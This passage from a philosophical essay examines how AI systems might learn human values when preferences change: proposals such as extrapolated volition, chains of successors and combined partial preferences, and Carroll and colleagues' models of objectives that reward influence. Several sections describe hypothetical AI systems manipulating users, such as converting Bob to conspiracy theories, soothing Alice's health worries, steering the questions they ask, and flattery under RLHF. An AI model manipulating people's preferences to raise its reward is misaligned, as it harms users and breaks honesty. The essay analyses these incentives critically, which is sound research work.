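This reply works if the ideal self is only reacting to the contrast, but not if it has acquired new values. Shemmer's labourer, once idealised, might sincerely think that a life without mathematics is pointless. Another commenter suggests that the ideal self would recommend improving the actual person rather than killing her. But this improvement would still replace the labourer's life with one that suits somebody else.

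Choosing the parliament's members at random would also be risky. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, insane members would have a majority. And if the system has to simulate the members in great detail, it might create beings with moral claims of their own.

### A simulated person with centuries to think

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. According to the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the designers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which the simulated person will spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI system's goal is to maximise whatever utility function that person finally produces. The system doesn't have to run the simulation, because it could estimate the person's conclusions. The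 goal is still exactly defined, just as the number of primes below some enormous figure is exactly defined even if we can't calculate it.

Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that technical decisions about the simulation are decisions about values. For instance, the designers might leave out hunger because hungry people think badly and are less charitable, but knowing what hunger is like may be part of why we care about other people's suffering. The designers also have to choose whose brain to model, at what age to start, what surroundings to simulate and when to stop. Nobody has useful intuitions about how many centuries the simulation should last, even though people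 have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years.

A speaker in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worries instead that simulating a whole person reproduces her biases and her concern for status along with her reasoning. The speaker would extrapolate only from the standards that people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. This might filter out some bad reasoning, but the designers would have to decide which of a person's thoughts express her standards and which distort them.

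### Handing the decision to tomorrow's self

Christiano later gave two reasons for changing the proposal. An AI system might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and a simulated person in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report he wrote with colleagues, replaces the single long simulation with a chain of people living fairly normal lives.

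Suppose the system is deciding whether to lock Ines's door. It predicts what she will be like tomorrow in either case, and she chooses which version should make the next decision. If one of them has missed a meal, she will probably choose the other. That version then chooses between possible versions of herself on the following day, and so on. Eventually, someone in the chain is wise enough to judge the distant consequences of what the system does today. Ines can also choose somebody else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely.

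The system has to predict the whole chain of later versions of the person, but not in detail, because whatever those versions conclude about the good life, they will almost certainly be glad that the system kept them safe and gained resources for them. The method also needs the system to answer questions about its predictions honestly, and most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about how to ensure this.

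### Combining the preferences a person already has

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts from partial preferences, his term for simple comparisons that a person makes within her own mental model of a situation, and does not depend on simulating anyone's reflection. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the method sorts partial preferences into levels, with preferences about preferences above preferences about the world. It then combines them from the top down, revising the procedure after each level, until it produces a single utility function over possible histories of the world.

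Suppose Pavel's shame gives him a preference of strength 6 for managing alone after his operation, and his affection for his sister gives him a preference of strength 4 for letting her look after him. At the next level up, he wants his shame to count for only half as much. Working downwards, the method reduces the 6 to 3, so his sister's care wins by 4 to 3. Now suppose he has the wish about shame only to please his sister, and at a still higher level he wants to ignore any wish about himself that he has only to please other people. The method then discards the wish about shame, and managing alone wins by 6 to 4.

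Armstrong expects the method to avoid obvious disasters. A system that knew only that people dislike pain might end close relationships because they sometimes hurt, but one that combined people's partial preferences would not, because hardly anyone's favour total loneliness. The argument is convincing for outcomes that nearly everyone can already imagine and would hate, but less convincing for unfamiliar ones. Armstrong went on to study how a system could extend concepts to new situations, such as deciding whether a novel combination of sausage and bread counts as a hot dog (AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). A system would need to extend a person's dislike of pushy salesmen in a similar way before using it to predict what she would think of brain surgery like Vera's.

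The aim of producing a utility function is controversial. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of what people's values mean to them, and that using utility functions neglects the possibility that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. Ines may have no rate at which she would trade achievement for companionship, but any utility function would imply one.

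### Starting from someone who has already changed

The proposals leave different things to the designers:

| Proposal | What stays fixed | What can change | Who chooses the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The people whose wishes the system first extrapolates | Their beliefs and values, and later the procedure itself | The programmers |
| Parliament of one person's versions | The rules for voting and trading | Each version's values | Whoever selects the starting times and paths |
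| One simulated person | The brain model, the surroundings and the time allowed | Anything the person comes to believe or want | Whoever selects the person and the age |
| Chain of successors | The method of choosing each successor | The successors' values and concepts | The designers, who begin with the person as she is today |
| Combined partial preferences | The preferences the system finds and the first rules for combining them | How much each preference counts, and the rules for lower levels | The designers, who choose which preferences to collect |

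According to Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI system in the last proposal does most of the work of inferring preferences, but people have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis.

None of these starting points is neutral if someone has already influenced the person. Armstrong's method would begin with the wish to be miserly that Jane's surgeon gave her, and might strengthen it. A chain of successors would start with the miser who woke up after the operation, and she would probably hand her decisions to someone who would look after her money. The designers of a simulation could model Jane as she was before the operation, but only if they knew about the operation and had decided that its effects shouldn't count.

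If we extrapolate the wishes of all humankind, manipulating Jane affects the result much less, since she is only one person among billions. But the result doesn't show what would be good for Jane, and the method gives no protection against an influence that has reached nearly everybody.

### How the prediction itself can manipulate

A person's simulated reflection can go wrong even if nobody has interfered with her beforehand. Over centuries of simulated thinking, she will encounter many arguments, and some unsound ones will persuade her. A system that searches for the arguments she finds most convincing will select for persuasiveness rather than soundness, even if nobody intended this.

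Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes how an advanced system that learns values by asking questions could steer people towards particular answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use ambiguous words and leading questions. It could also choose its examples. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. If the system is supposed to generalise from simple cases, its choice between these two may determine the principle it arrives at. These methods would also work on a simulated person, whom the system could restart whenever she gave an answer other than the one it was steering her towards.

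The system could influence Ines without leading questions, just by choosing the order of her two books. If the observatory post were easier to get for her, the system would only have to predict what she would want after reading the essay first. Both the prediction and everything she read would be accurate.

One precaution is to prevent the AI system from affecting what happens in the simulation. The system then can't choose the evidence, but somebody still has to, and the simulated person can still talk herself into a bad idea. This precaution also can't be used with the chain of successors, because the system is supposed to protect those people and take part in their lives.

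### Comparing many runs

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and his colleagues propose a way to detect manipulation even when nobody understands how it works. They describe someone who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer chose to get more paperclips made. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. If she looked back over those years, she would find nothing wrong with how she reached this conclusion.

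Before she saw the advertisement, however, she had no strong preference for it over many others she might have watched. Nearly all the versions of her who watched something else think a world devoted to paperclips would be bad. The system can therefore discount the enthusiast's conclusion as an outlier, even without information about how the advertisement worked.

This is a clever test for rare influences, and its designers argue that subtle manipulation is rare unless someone selects it very carefully. The test is less useful when the runs divide more evenly. If the system randomises the order of Ines's two books, about half the versions of her will choose the observatory and the other half will choose her home town. The result shows that the order matters, but not which version to trust.

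Comparing runs also becomes less reliable as they get longer. Suppose that in each simulated year there is a 1 per cent chance that the person meets an idea that permanently takes over her thinking. After ten years, this has happened in about 10 per cent of the runs, so the large majority are unaffected. After a hundred years, it has happened in 63 per cent, and after five hundred in more than 99 per cent, so following the majority would mean accepting the idea.

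Christiano and his colleagues give another case in which the majority is wrong. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, most simulated people would go mad, and the sane ones would look like victims of an unusual influence. They suggest favouring conditions like those humans are adapted to. This rule works well for air but is riskier for upbringing, because for the woman who grew up believing that wives should eat last, familiar conditions include the customs that taught her this.

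### Taking small steps

Each person in the chain of successors has to judge only someone very like herself, whom she can understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* admits that small errors could build up along the chain, but points out that we run the same risk in ordinary life, since our choices each day affect who we will be the next.

However, a person can accept every step of a change that she would reject as a whole. Suppose the altruist accepts any successor who cares about other people at least 99 per cent as much as she does, and each successor applies the same rule to the next. If she changes once a day and each change only just passes, her successor after a year has less than 3 per cent of her original concern for others. The altruist refused to read the novel, but this process could turn her into an egoist without any successor objecting.

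Christiano has sketched a scoring rule that might catch this. At each step, the person estimates how much of what she values she would lose by becoming the next version of herself, and the system multiplies together the fractions that remain. A loss of 1 per cent a day would bring the score below 3 per cent after a year, so the system would avoid plans with that result. But the rule works only if she notices each loss and still minds it. If her standards slip slightly before her altruism does, she may report no loss on any day of the year.

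Continuing the process until the person no longer wants to change doesn't help either, since someone completely captured by an idea may not want to change. Armstrong raises a general worry of this kind in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* about processes whose own standards determine when they are finished, such as reflective equilibrium and some of Christiano's designs.

### Letting an earlier self check the result

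To catch gradual changes, the system could show the final result to the person as she was at the start. Yudkowsky considers a similar check for humankind, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, and so could reject the outcome but not redesign it. Yudkowsky would also limit the programmers to about three attempts, because with more they might pick the outcome they personally liked best.

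Yudkowsky is unsure about the check because earlier people can be shocked by real improvements. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. Similarly, Mina at five would have vetoed becoming a woman who loves books. Letting an earlier self block any change she dislikes produces preference lock-in, and an earlier self who has already met Jane's surgeon may approve of the wrong changes.

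The system could try to explain the result to Mina before she decides. This would help her, at least when she was a little older, but it would also give the system another opportunity to persuade her. It also might not be able to warn her about manipulation. The methods in *Eliciting latent knowledge* aim at honest answers to questions that people already understand. If a clever plan changed her values in a way she couldn't understand, a system built with those methods might truthfully tell her, in her terms, that the change was due to chance.

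Christiano and his colleagues therefore add the further safeguard that the people who evaluate a possible future should not be the people living in it. Otherwise, the system could get a high score by making its future judges easy to please. Under this rule, rewiring Vera doesn't raise its score, because her enthusiasm afterwards doesn't count.

This is the opposite of Bykvist's diagonal rule, which judges each life by the attitudes of the person leading it. Christiano and his colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator may have different preferences from anyone in the future she is evaluating. The safeguard works in Vera's case because of that difference. But it would also require someone who had never learned to care about Classics to evaluate Callard's doctorate in Classics.

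## Objectives for AI systems that influence the preferences they learn

Most proposals for predicting a person's reflective wishes describe systems that nobody has built. Existing systems learn people's preferences from their clicks, requests and ratings, and act on them straight away. The systems' actions can change what people want next, so designers have to decide which preferences the systems should serve.

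*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to ignore this and order her fast food, the assistant can obey either the earlier instruction or the later one. But if its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might achieve that better by soothing her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt. She would then be truly satisfied, although the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

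### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe such tasks as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number given by a fixed reward function. The system has to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind the person could be in. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

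$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states the outside world can be in, and $s_t$ is its state at step $t$.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and $\theta_t$ is hers at step $t$. A cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her ratings.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system, and $a_t$ is the one it takes at step $t$.
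- $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ is the probability of each possible next state of the world and the person, given their present states and the system's action.
- $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the reward that the person would give to a step if she judged it from cognitive state $\theta$.

The person can use the standards of one state of mind to judge a step that happens while she is in another. The reward functions are therefore like the rows of Bykvist's grid, each of which gives one possible self's attitude to every life. The model also includes the probabilities of moving from one row to another, which the AI system can affect.

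Modelling how a person's preferences change does not determine which of their selves should judge the outcome, so the designers still have to choose an objective. The objective gives a score to each possible course of events over the system's horizon, $H$, which is the number of steps it plans for. The designers can then always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function.

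Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through. A policy $\pi$ influences her if it changes the probabilities of these sequences:

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the user, even as a side effect. Suppose designers reward a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happens to change its users. The objective then creates an influence incentive, even though changing users doesn't increase the reward. The definition covers both good and bad influence, including the way a good tutor changes students.

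It can be hard to say what would count as an AI system doing nothing. Researchers studying social media feeds have compared them with showing the newest posts first, with random recommendations, and with no platform at all. The same feed might count as influencing someone under one of these comparisons but not under another.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him one makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original views. These are his rewards for each action:

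| Bob's views when he judges | System does nothing | System shows him a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original views | 10 | -100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | -100 | 100 |

Before Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he wants the system never to show them to him, even if he comes to believe in them. Once he believes in them, he wants the system always to show them to him, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call this problem normative ambiguity.

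If Bob judges each step by his views at that step, the first conspiracy theory scores -100, because he does not yet believe in conspiracy theories, and each later one scores 100. Over $H$ steps, influencing him at every step scores $-100+100(H-1)$, while doing nothing scores $10H$. A single conspiracy theory is enough to convert him, so if he instead judges every step by his final views, he gives 100 even to the action that converted him.

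| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence, judged by current views | Influence, judged by final views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | -100 | 100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | 300 |

Influence pays from a horizon of three steps if Bob's current views count, and immediately if his final views count.

Someone who favours judging by current views might say that if conversion were bad for Bob, he would have given the first step a much lower number. With a horizon of 100 steps, that number would have to be below -8,900 to protect him. But if the original Bob may adjust his numbers to get the outcome he prefers, so may the conspiracy theorist he becomes, and neither would have a reason to stop. Like Pettigrew's weighted sum, this sum assumes that both selves use the same scale.

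Scoring each step by a person's preferences at that step can favour influencing them even if they always prefer inaction. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, she rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Ten steps of inaction score 50. Influencing her for nine steps and then stopping scores 185, with 0 for the first step, 20 for each of the next eight and 25 for the last.

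Bykvist accepts the same kind of result for Clara, who would always prefer the village, whereas Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgment that all of a person's selves share. Bykvist's view is plausible if the influenced self's higher ratings mean that her life goes better, but they might only mean that she has become more generous in her ratings.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period counts each click when the user makes it, so it serves current preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare answers after reading them. Their ratings reflect any effect the answers had on them, such as flattery, so this method resembles judging by final preferences. These resemblances depend on simplifying assumptions,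 such as that the system's observations reveal the user's state of mind. We can use them to predict which behaviour the training would reward, but we need experiments to find out what the systems do.

### Serving the preferences a person starts with

Ignoring all of Bob's later preferences might seem safer. If his original views are the standard throughout, each conspiracy theory scores -100 and the system leaves him alone.

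Serving someone's initial preferences can require changing that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He never gets started. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would come to dislike living as a poet. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is still to make him a poet and encourage him endlessly to remain one. As a poet, he rates each step of his life -10, but the policy would be the same if he rated it -1,000, because the ratings he gives as a poet don't count.

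Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to keep someone dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has. Someone who gives weight to unconditional ambitions could reply that Derek wanted to write poetry even if it made him unhappy, so his life as a poet is at least partly a success. This reply is harder to believe the longer he wants to stop.

Serving initial preferences can also produce preference lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The system will keep him a conspiracy theorist, and if he loses his beliefs, it will convert him again. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because each month he would ask for the same things.

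An AI system might influence a person's preferences without persuasion. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the kitchen game *Overcooked*, a woman and a robot make soup together. She can put onions in pots or deliver plates of soup, and doing either task makes her like it more. Her liking for onions runs from 0 to 1, and each onion she puts in a pot moves it halfway from its current value to 1, so one onion takes it from 0 to 0.5. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore has an incentive to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would raise the team's score.

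If the robot serves her current preferences instead, it has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she can collect more reward once she enjoys onions. Her new liking for onions would be an adaptive preference that the robot created by narrowing her options.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the reward that the person in state $\theta$ would give to step $t$, and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total of these rewards if the system follows policy $\pi$. For every objective except the last, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

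| Objective | Formula | Motivation | Failure | Philosophical rule it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a step should judge it | Rewards turning her into someone who gives higher ratings | Concurrentism and the diagonal rule |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores every self except the one the system has finished influencing | Approval by the resulting self |
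| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | There seems to be no point in changing preferences that will not count | Lock-in, or a life she comes to dislike | Sidgwick's test |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})R_\theta(t)$ | Her standards should develop as they would have without the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on improving her standards | Judging by the self she would have been without the influence |
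| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that do not influence her | Current preferences are a good guide if the system cannot alter them | Often leaves little except inaction | Concurrentism with a ban on influence |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the current step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change it | Rewards influence that pays immediately | Satisfying the desire of the moment |
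| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One state of mind, $\theta^*$, is the right judge | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can change her into someone else | The ideal self, as in coherent extrapolated volition |
| ParetoUD | $EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every $\theta$, choosing a policy that no other such policy improves on for one self without a loss to another | The system should leave no possible self worse off | Often permits only inaction | Requiring all of a person's possible selves to agree |

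A third example helps to compare them. A website can show a reader ordinary news, which counts as doing nothing, or misleading headlines. She initially gives the misleading headlines higher ratings, but they leave her disillusioned, and she gives lower ratings afterwards. The best policies are as follows, assuming that the system plans at least three steps ahead for Bob and that the privileged judge is the person as she or he was at the start:

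| Objective | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step, then a misleading headline |
| Final reward | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Misleading headlines |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Misleading headlines |
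| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Misleading headlines |
| Privileged reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Misleading headlines |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Under final reward, the system stops encouraging Derek just before the end. He then regains his old ambition and approves of a life he disliked while living it. Under the natural shifts objective, the system also makes him a poet, because this objective evaluates his life by the preferences he would have had without the assistant, and he would have kept his ambition.

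Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a troubling result in all three cases, and they do so by recommending inaction every time.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a person with two reward functions. The system can switch her from the first to the second by taking a certain action, she can never switch back, and nothing happens by chance. If some policy after the switch earns a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy without it, then every best policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

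This is because the system loses reward only once by changing her but gains from the change at every later step. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and raises her average reward from 10 to 11, the system makes up the loss after about 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can return to his original views, but influencing him benefits the system for the same reason. The theorem also doesn't imply that all long-term planning leads to influence, since the system gains only if the person gives higher ratings after the change.

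Shortening the horizon over which a system optimises removes some influence, because the system has less time to change the person and benefit from the change. But it can also leave later harms out of the system's calculations. A website that optimises only one step ahead will choose misleading headlines, while one with a longer horizon will take into account that they lower later ratings. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They add that a longer horizon might also allow such a system to learn how to make its users addicted.

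Influence can sometimes yield more total reward than doing nothing over medium horizons, but not over short or long ones. Suppose doing nothing gives a reward of 1 at every step, while influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
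| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to prevent this influence would cause it.

It may be unclear how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a video site chooses one video at a time but predicts how each choice will affect the user's total viewing time. Its engineers regularly retrain the predictor on what users did under the previous version. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that a system planning for the whole session would choose.

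### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence, but only if, in every cognitive state they could reach, the person would rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. This resembles a condition that Pettigrew has proposed for nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice to steer people towards one option. Pettigrew's condition is that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it, whereas L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had required only the later judgement.

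This test never compares one self's numbers with another's, so the numbers don't need a common scale. It also permits some valuable changes. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided would be worst, so both forms of persuasion pass. But the test doesn't determine which one the system should choose, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide Taylor's career.

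In Bob's case, the test permits only inaction. Judged by his original views, one conspiracy theory in three steps brings the total to at most 10 + 10 - 100 = -80, compared with 30 for doing nothing. No later benefit to Bob as a conspiracy theorist can make up for this, because the original Bob has a veto.

The conspiracy theorist also has a veto, as does every other self the system could produce. Suppose an AI tutor could use cruel methods to turn a pupil into someone who hates all lessons, but never does so. That possible pupil would rate even good teaching as worse than inaction, and would therefore veto it. A more persuasive tutor could produce more such selves, so it might be permitted to do less. We could exclude selves that only cruelty would produce, but then we would need a test for which changes are legitimate.

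### The same numbers for a good influence

In a variant of the story about Bob, Diana is lying tired on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she assigns a value of 10 to being left alone and -100 to a nudge. When energetic, she assigns -100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even when she is judging times when she is tired.

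These are the same numbers as Bob's, and both people move between their states of mind in the same way. Any objective that uses only this information has to treat them alike. If we think the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, no such objective is right in both cases. Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, so not everyone will want to treat the cases differently, but anyone who does will have to add something to the model.

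An obvious way for an idealiser to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's is by whether the new preference depends on false beliefs. Bob's probably does, while Diana's need not. The model combines beliefs and preferences in one cognitive state, so this difference doesn't show. If we recorded beliefs separately, we could judge both cases by what each person would want with accurate beliefs.

That might protect Bob, but the same numbers could describe Oscar, whom a hypnotist makes love stamps without giving him any false belief. We might distinguish Oscar from Diana by adding that she hired a trainer, while he never agreed to hypnosis. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers can't realistically include every relevant fact like this for a system that deals with many kinds of people and situations.

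Their model's reward functions evaluate the system's actions and the states of the world, but they also leave out something that matters to many people, the change from one state of mind to another. In the model, Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories but not, directly, to becoming someone who likes them. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about such changes, though these preferences could change too.

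### Accepting influence but limiting it

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable. They consider ParetoUD too conservative, and would let a system shape people's preferences within limits. Their model divides a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of her identity, and general values. It treats her beliefs separately. It also distinguishes what the system does from how its designers have it present information and ask questions.

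The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, under several constraints. One is that conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over time, must stay below a limit. Another is reflective endorsement, which Kanwal and Tran write as

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\leq\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that happens, and $\theta_T$ is the person's preference state at the final time $T$. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back from that state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

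A system can easily satisfy this constraint through manipulation. If it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, the final Bob gives every step 100 and regrets nothing. The constraint can even encourage manipulation. Suppose a system has talked a woman into spending her savings on a boat, and she will soon regret it. The system can no longer prevent the purchase, but it can meet the limit by making her love sailing before the final time.

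The coherence constraint has a similar weakness. Ines is torn between achievement and companionship, and the system could end the conflict by removing her wish for companionship. Protection against manipulation therefore has to come mainly from other constraints. Kanwal and Tran require that the factual errors behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow, which helps Bob but not Oscar. When the system is unsure what a person wants, it should also preserve their options and their ability to change their mind.

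The most direct protection is a limit on how far the system may move someone's preferences from where they would be under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta(t)\leq\delta_{\max},\qquad \sum_t\Delta_\theta(t)\leq B$$

At each step, $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the distance $d$ between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline. It may never exceed $\delta_{\max}$, and its total over time may not exceed the budget $B$.

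This would rule out many drastic changes, but a small permanent change can use more of the budget than a large temporary one, because the total grows for as long as a change lasts. With $\delta_{\max}=0.5$ and $B=6$, a craving of size 0.5 that lasts ten steps uses 5 and is allowed, while a new love of books of size 0.1 that lasts a hundred steps uses 10 and is forbidden.

The formula also compares averages. If a system randomly chooses which of Ines's two books she reads first, her weight on achievement becomes either 0.675 or 0.325. The average is 0.5, where she started. If the baseline would leave her at 0.5, the measured influence is zero, even though the system is certain to change her preferences. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the probability of each outcome.

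Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline may vary, so that in education, for example, we might compare an AI tutor with a human one. This allows good teaching, but only because we already think a human tutor's influence is legitimate. They also recognise that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already heading for addiction. They leave the baseline, the distance and the limits open, and present the constraints as one possible set of normative choices.

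*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) takes a similar approach. It argues that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the less we can learn about their welfare from their purchases and engagement. It calls for stronger safeguards as that power grows, including reflective endorsement, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. A right to reverse the change would not help Oscar, who wants to keep his stamps. Independent measures would be harder to manipulate, but someone who thinks a person's good consists only in her idealised preferences would have to explain what those measures track.

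### The cost of holding people to their past

A limit on influence does nothing for someone whose assistant holds her back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build on Kanwal and Tran's work to model how assistants might slow changes in people's values. For a single user, leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, their model is

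$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t)$$

$V$ stands for the user's values, $M$ for the assistant's model of them, and $E$ for the values that would serve her best in current social conditions. The assistant pulls $V$ towards $M$ with strength $\alpha$, and experience pulls $V$ towards $E$ with strength $w$. The assistant updates $M$ at rate $\lambda$.

If $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$, the user eventually trails behind it by a distance of

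$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}v$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, $w=0.05$ and $v=0.002$, the distance is 0.04 without any pull from the assistant. It rises to 0.08 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and to 0.24 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. But the gap between the user and the assistant's model of her is $v/\lambda$, or 0.02, for every value of $\alpha$. So a user who trusts the assistant because it seems to understand her would notice no difference, however far it had held her back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

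The result follows largely from the assumption that the assistant only pulls people towards their past values. A real assistant might also tell them about the world and help them adapt. $E$ measures how well a person's values fit their society, which may differ from what is good for them. A woman who resists a cruel new custom scores poorly on this measure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity and say they make no ethical prescriptions.

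The model is still useful because it shows that lock-in can occur when an assistant's view of someone's preferences is always slightly out of date, even if the assistant doesn't keep her initial preferences forever. Updating faster, by raising $\lambda$ to 0.5, reduces the distance from 0.24 to 0.08. But an assistant that quickly adopts a user's latest values will also quickly adopt values that a manipulator has just given her.

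### Giving up preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll wrote with Tan Zhi-Xuan, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, questions whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. People construct many of their preferences from their reasons and values, and these preferences vary with context and over time. When preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what serving them would mean. Learning a reward function may work for a narrow task in which someone is willing to trade her aims against one another, but the authors think it is unsuitable for a general assistant.

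They propose that a system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate these standards. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a person's changing selves against one another.

Roles can supply some of the information missing from the numbers for Bob and Diana. People hire trainers partly to push them when they are tired, so a nudge can be part of the job. A news service does not have similar permission to turn its readers into conspiracy theorists. We allow a teacher to give pupils new interests but would object if a bank did so to sell them loans.

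This may be a better way to design an assistant, because the designers don't have to decide which of Alice's preferences should take priority. They could agree on how an assistant should treat earlier instructions, and when it should remind her of them before ordering the fast food. But such standards can't fully replace an account of what is good for her. A good assistant is supposed to care whether its help benefits her, and if she asks whether she would be better off giving up her diet, it needs some idea of what would make that true.

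## Detecting whether AI systems change what people want

Whatever objective designers choose, someone still has to check whether the finished system changes what its users want. Suppose Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food, starts ordering burgers after using it for six months. She may now believe that burgers are healthier than she used to think, she may still know they are unhealthy but care less about her health, or she may just have had a tiring month.

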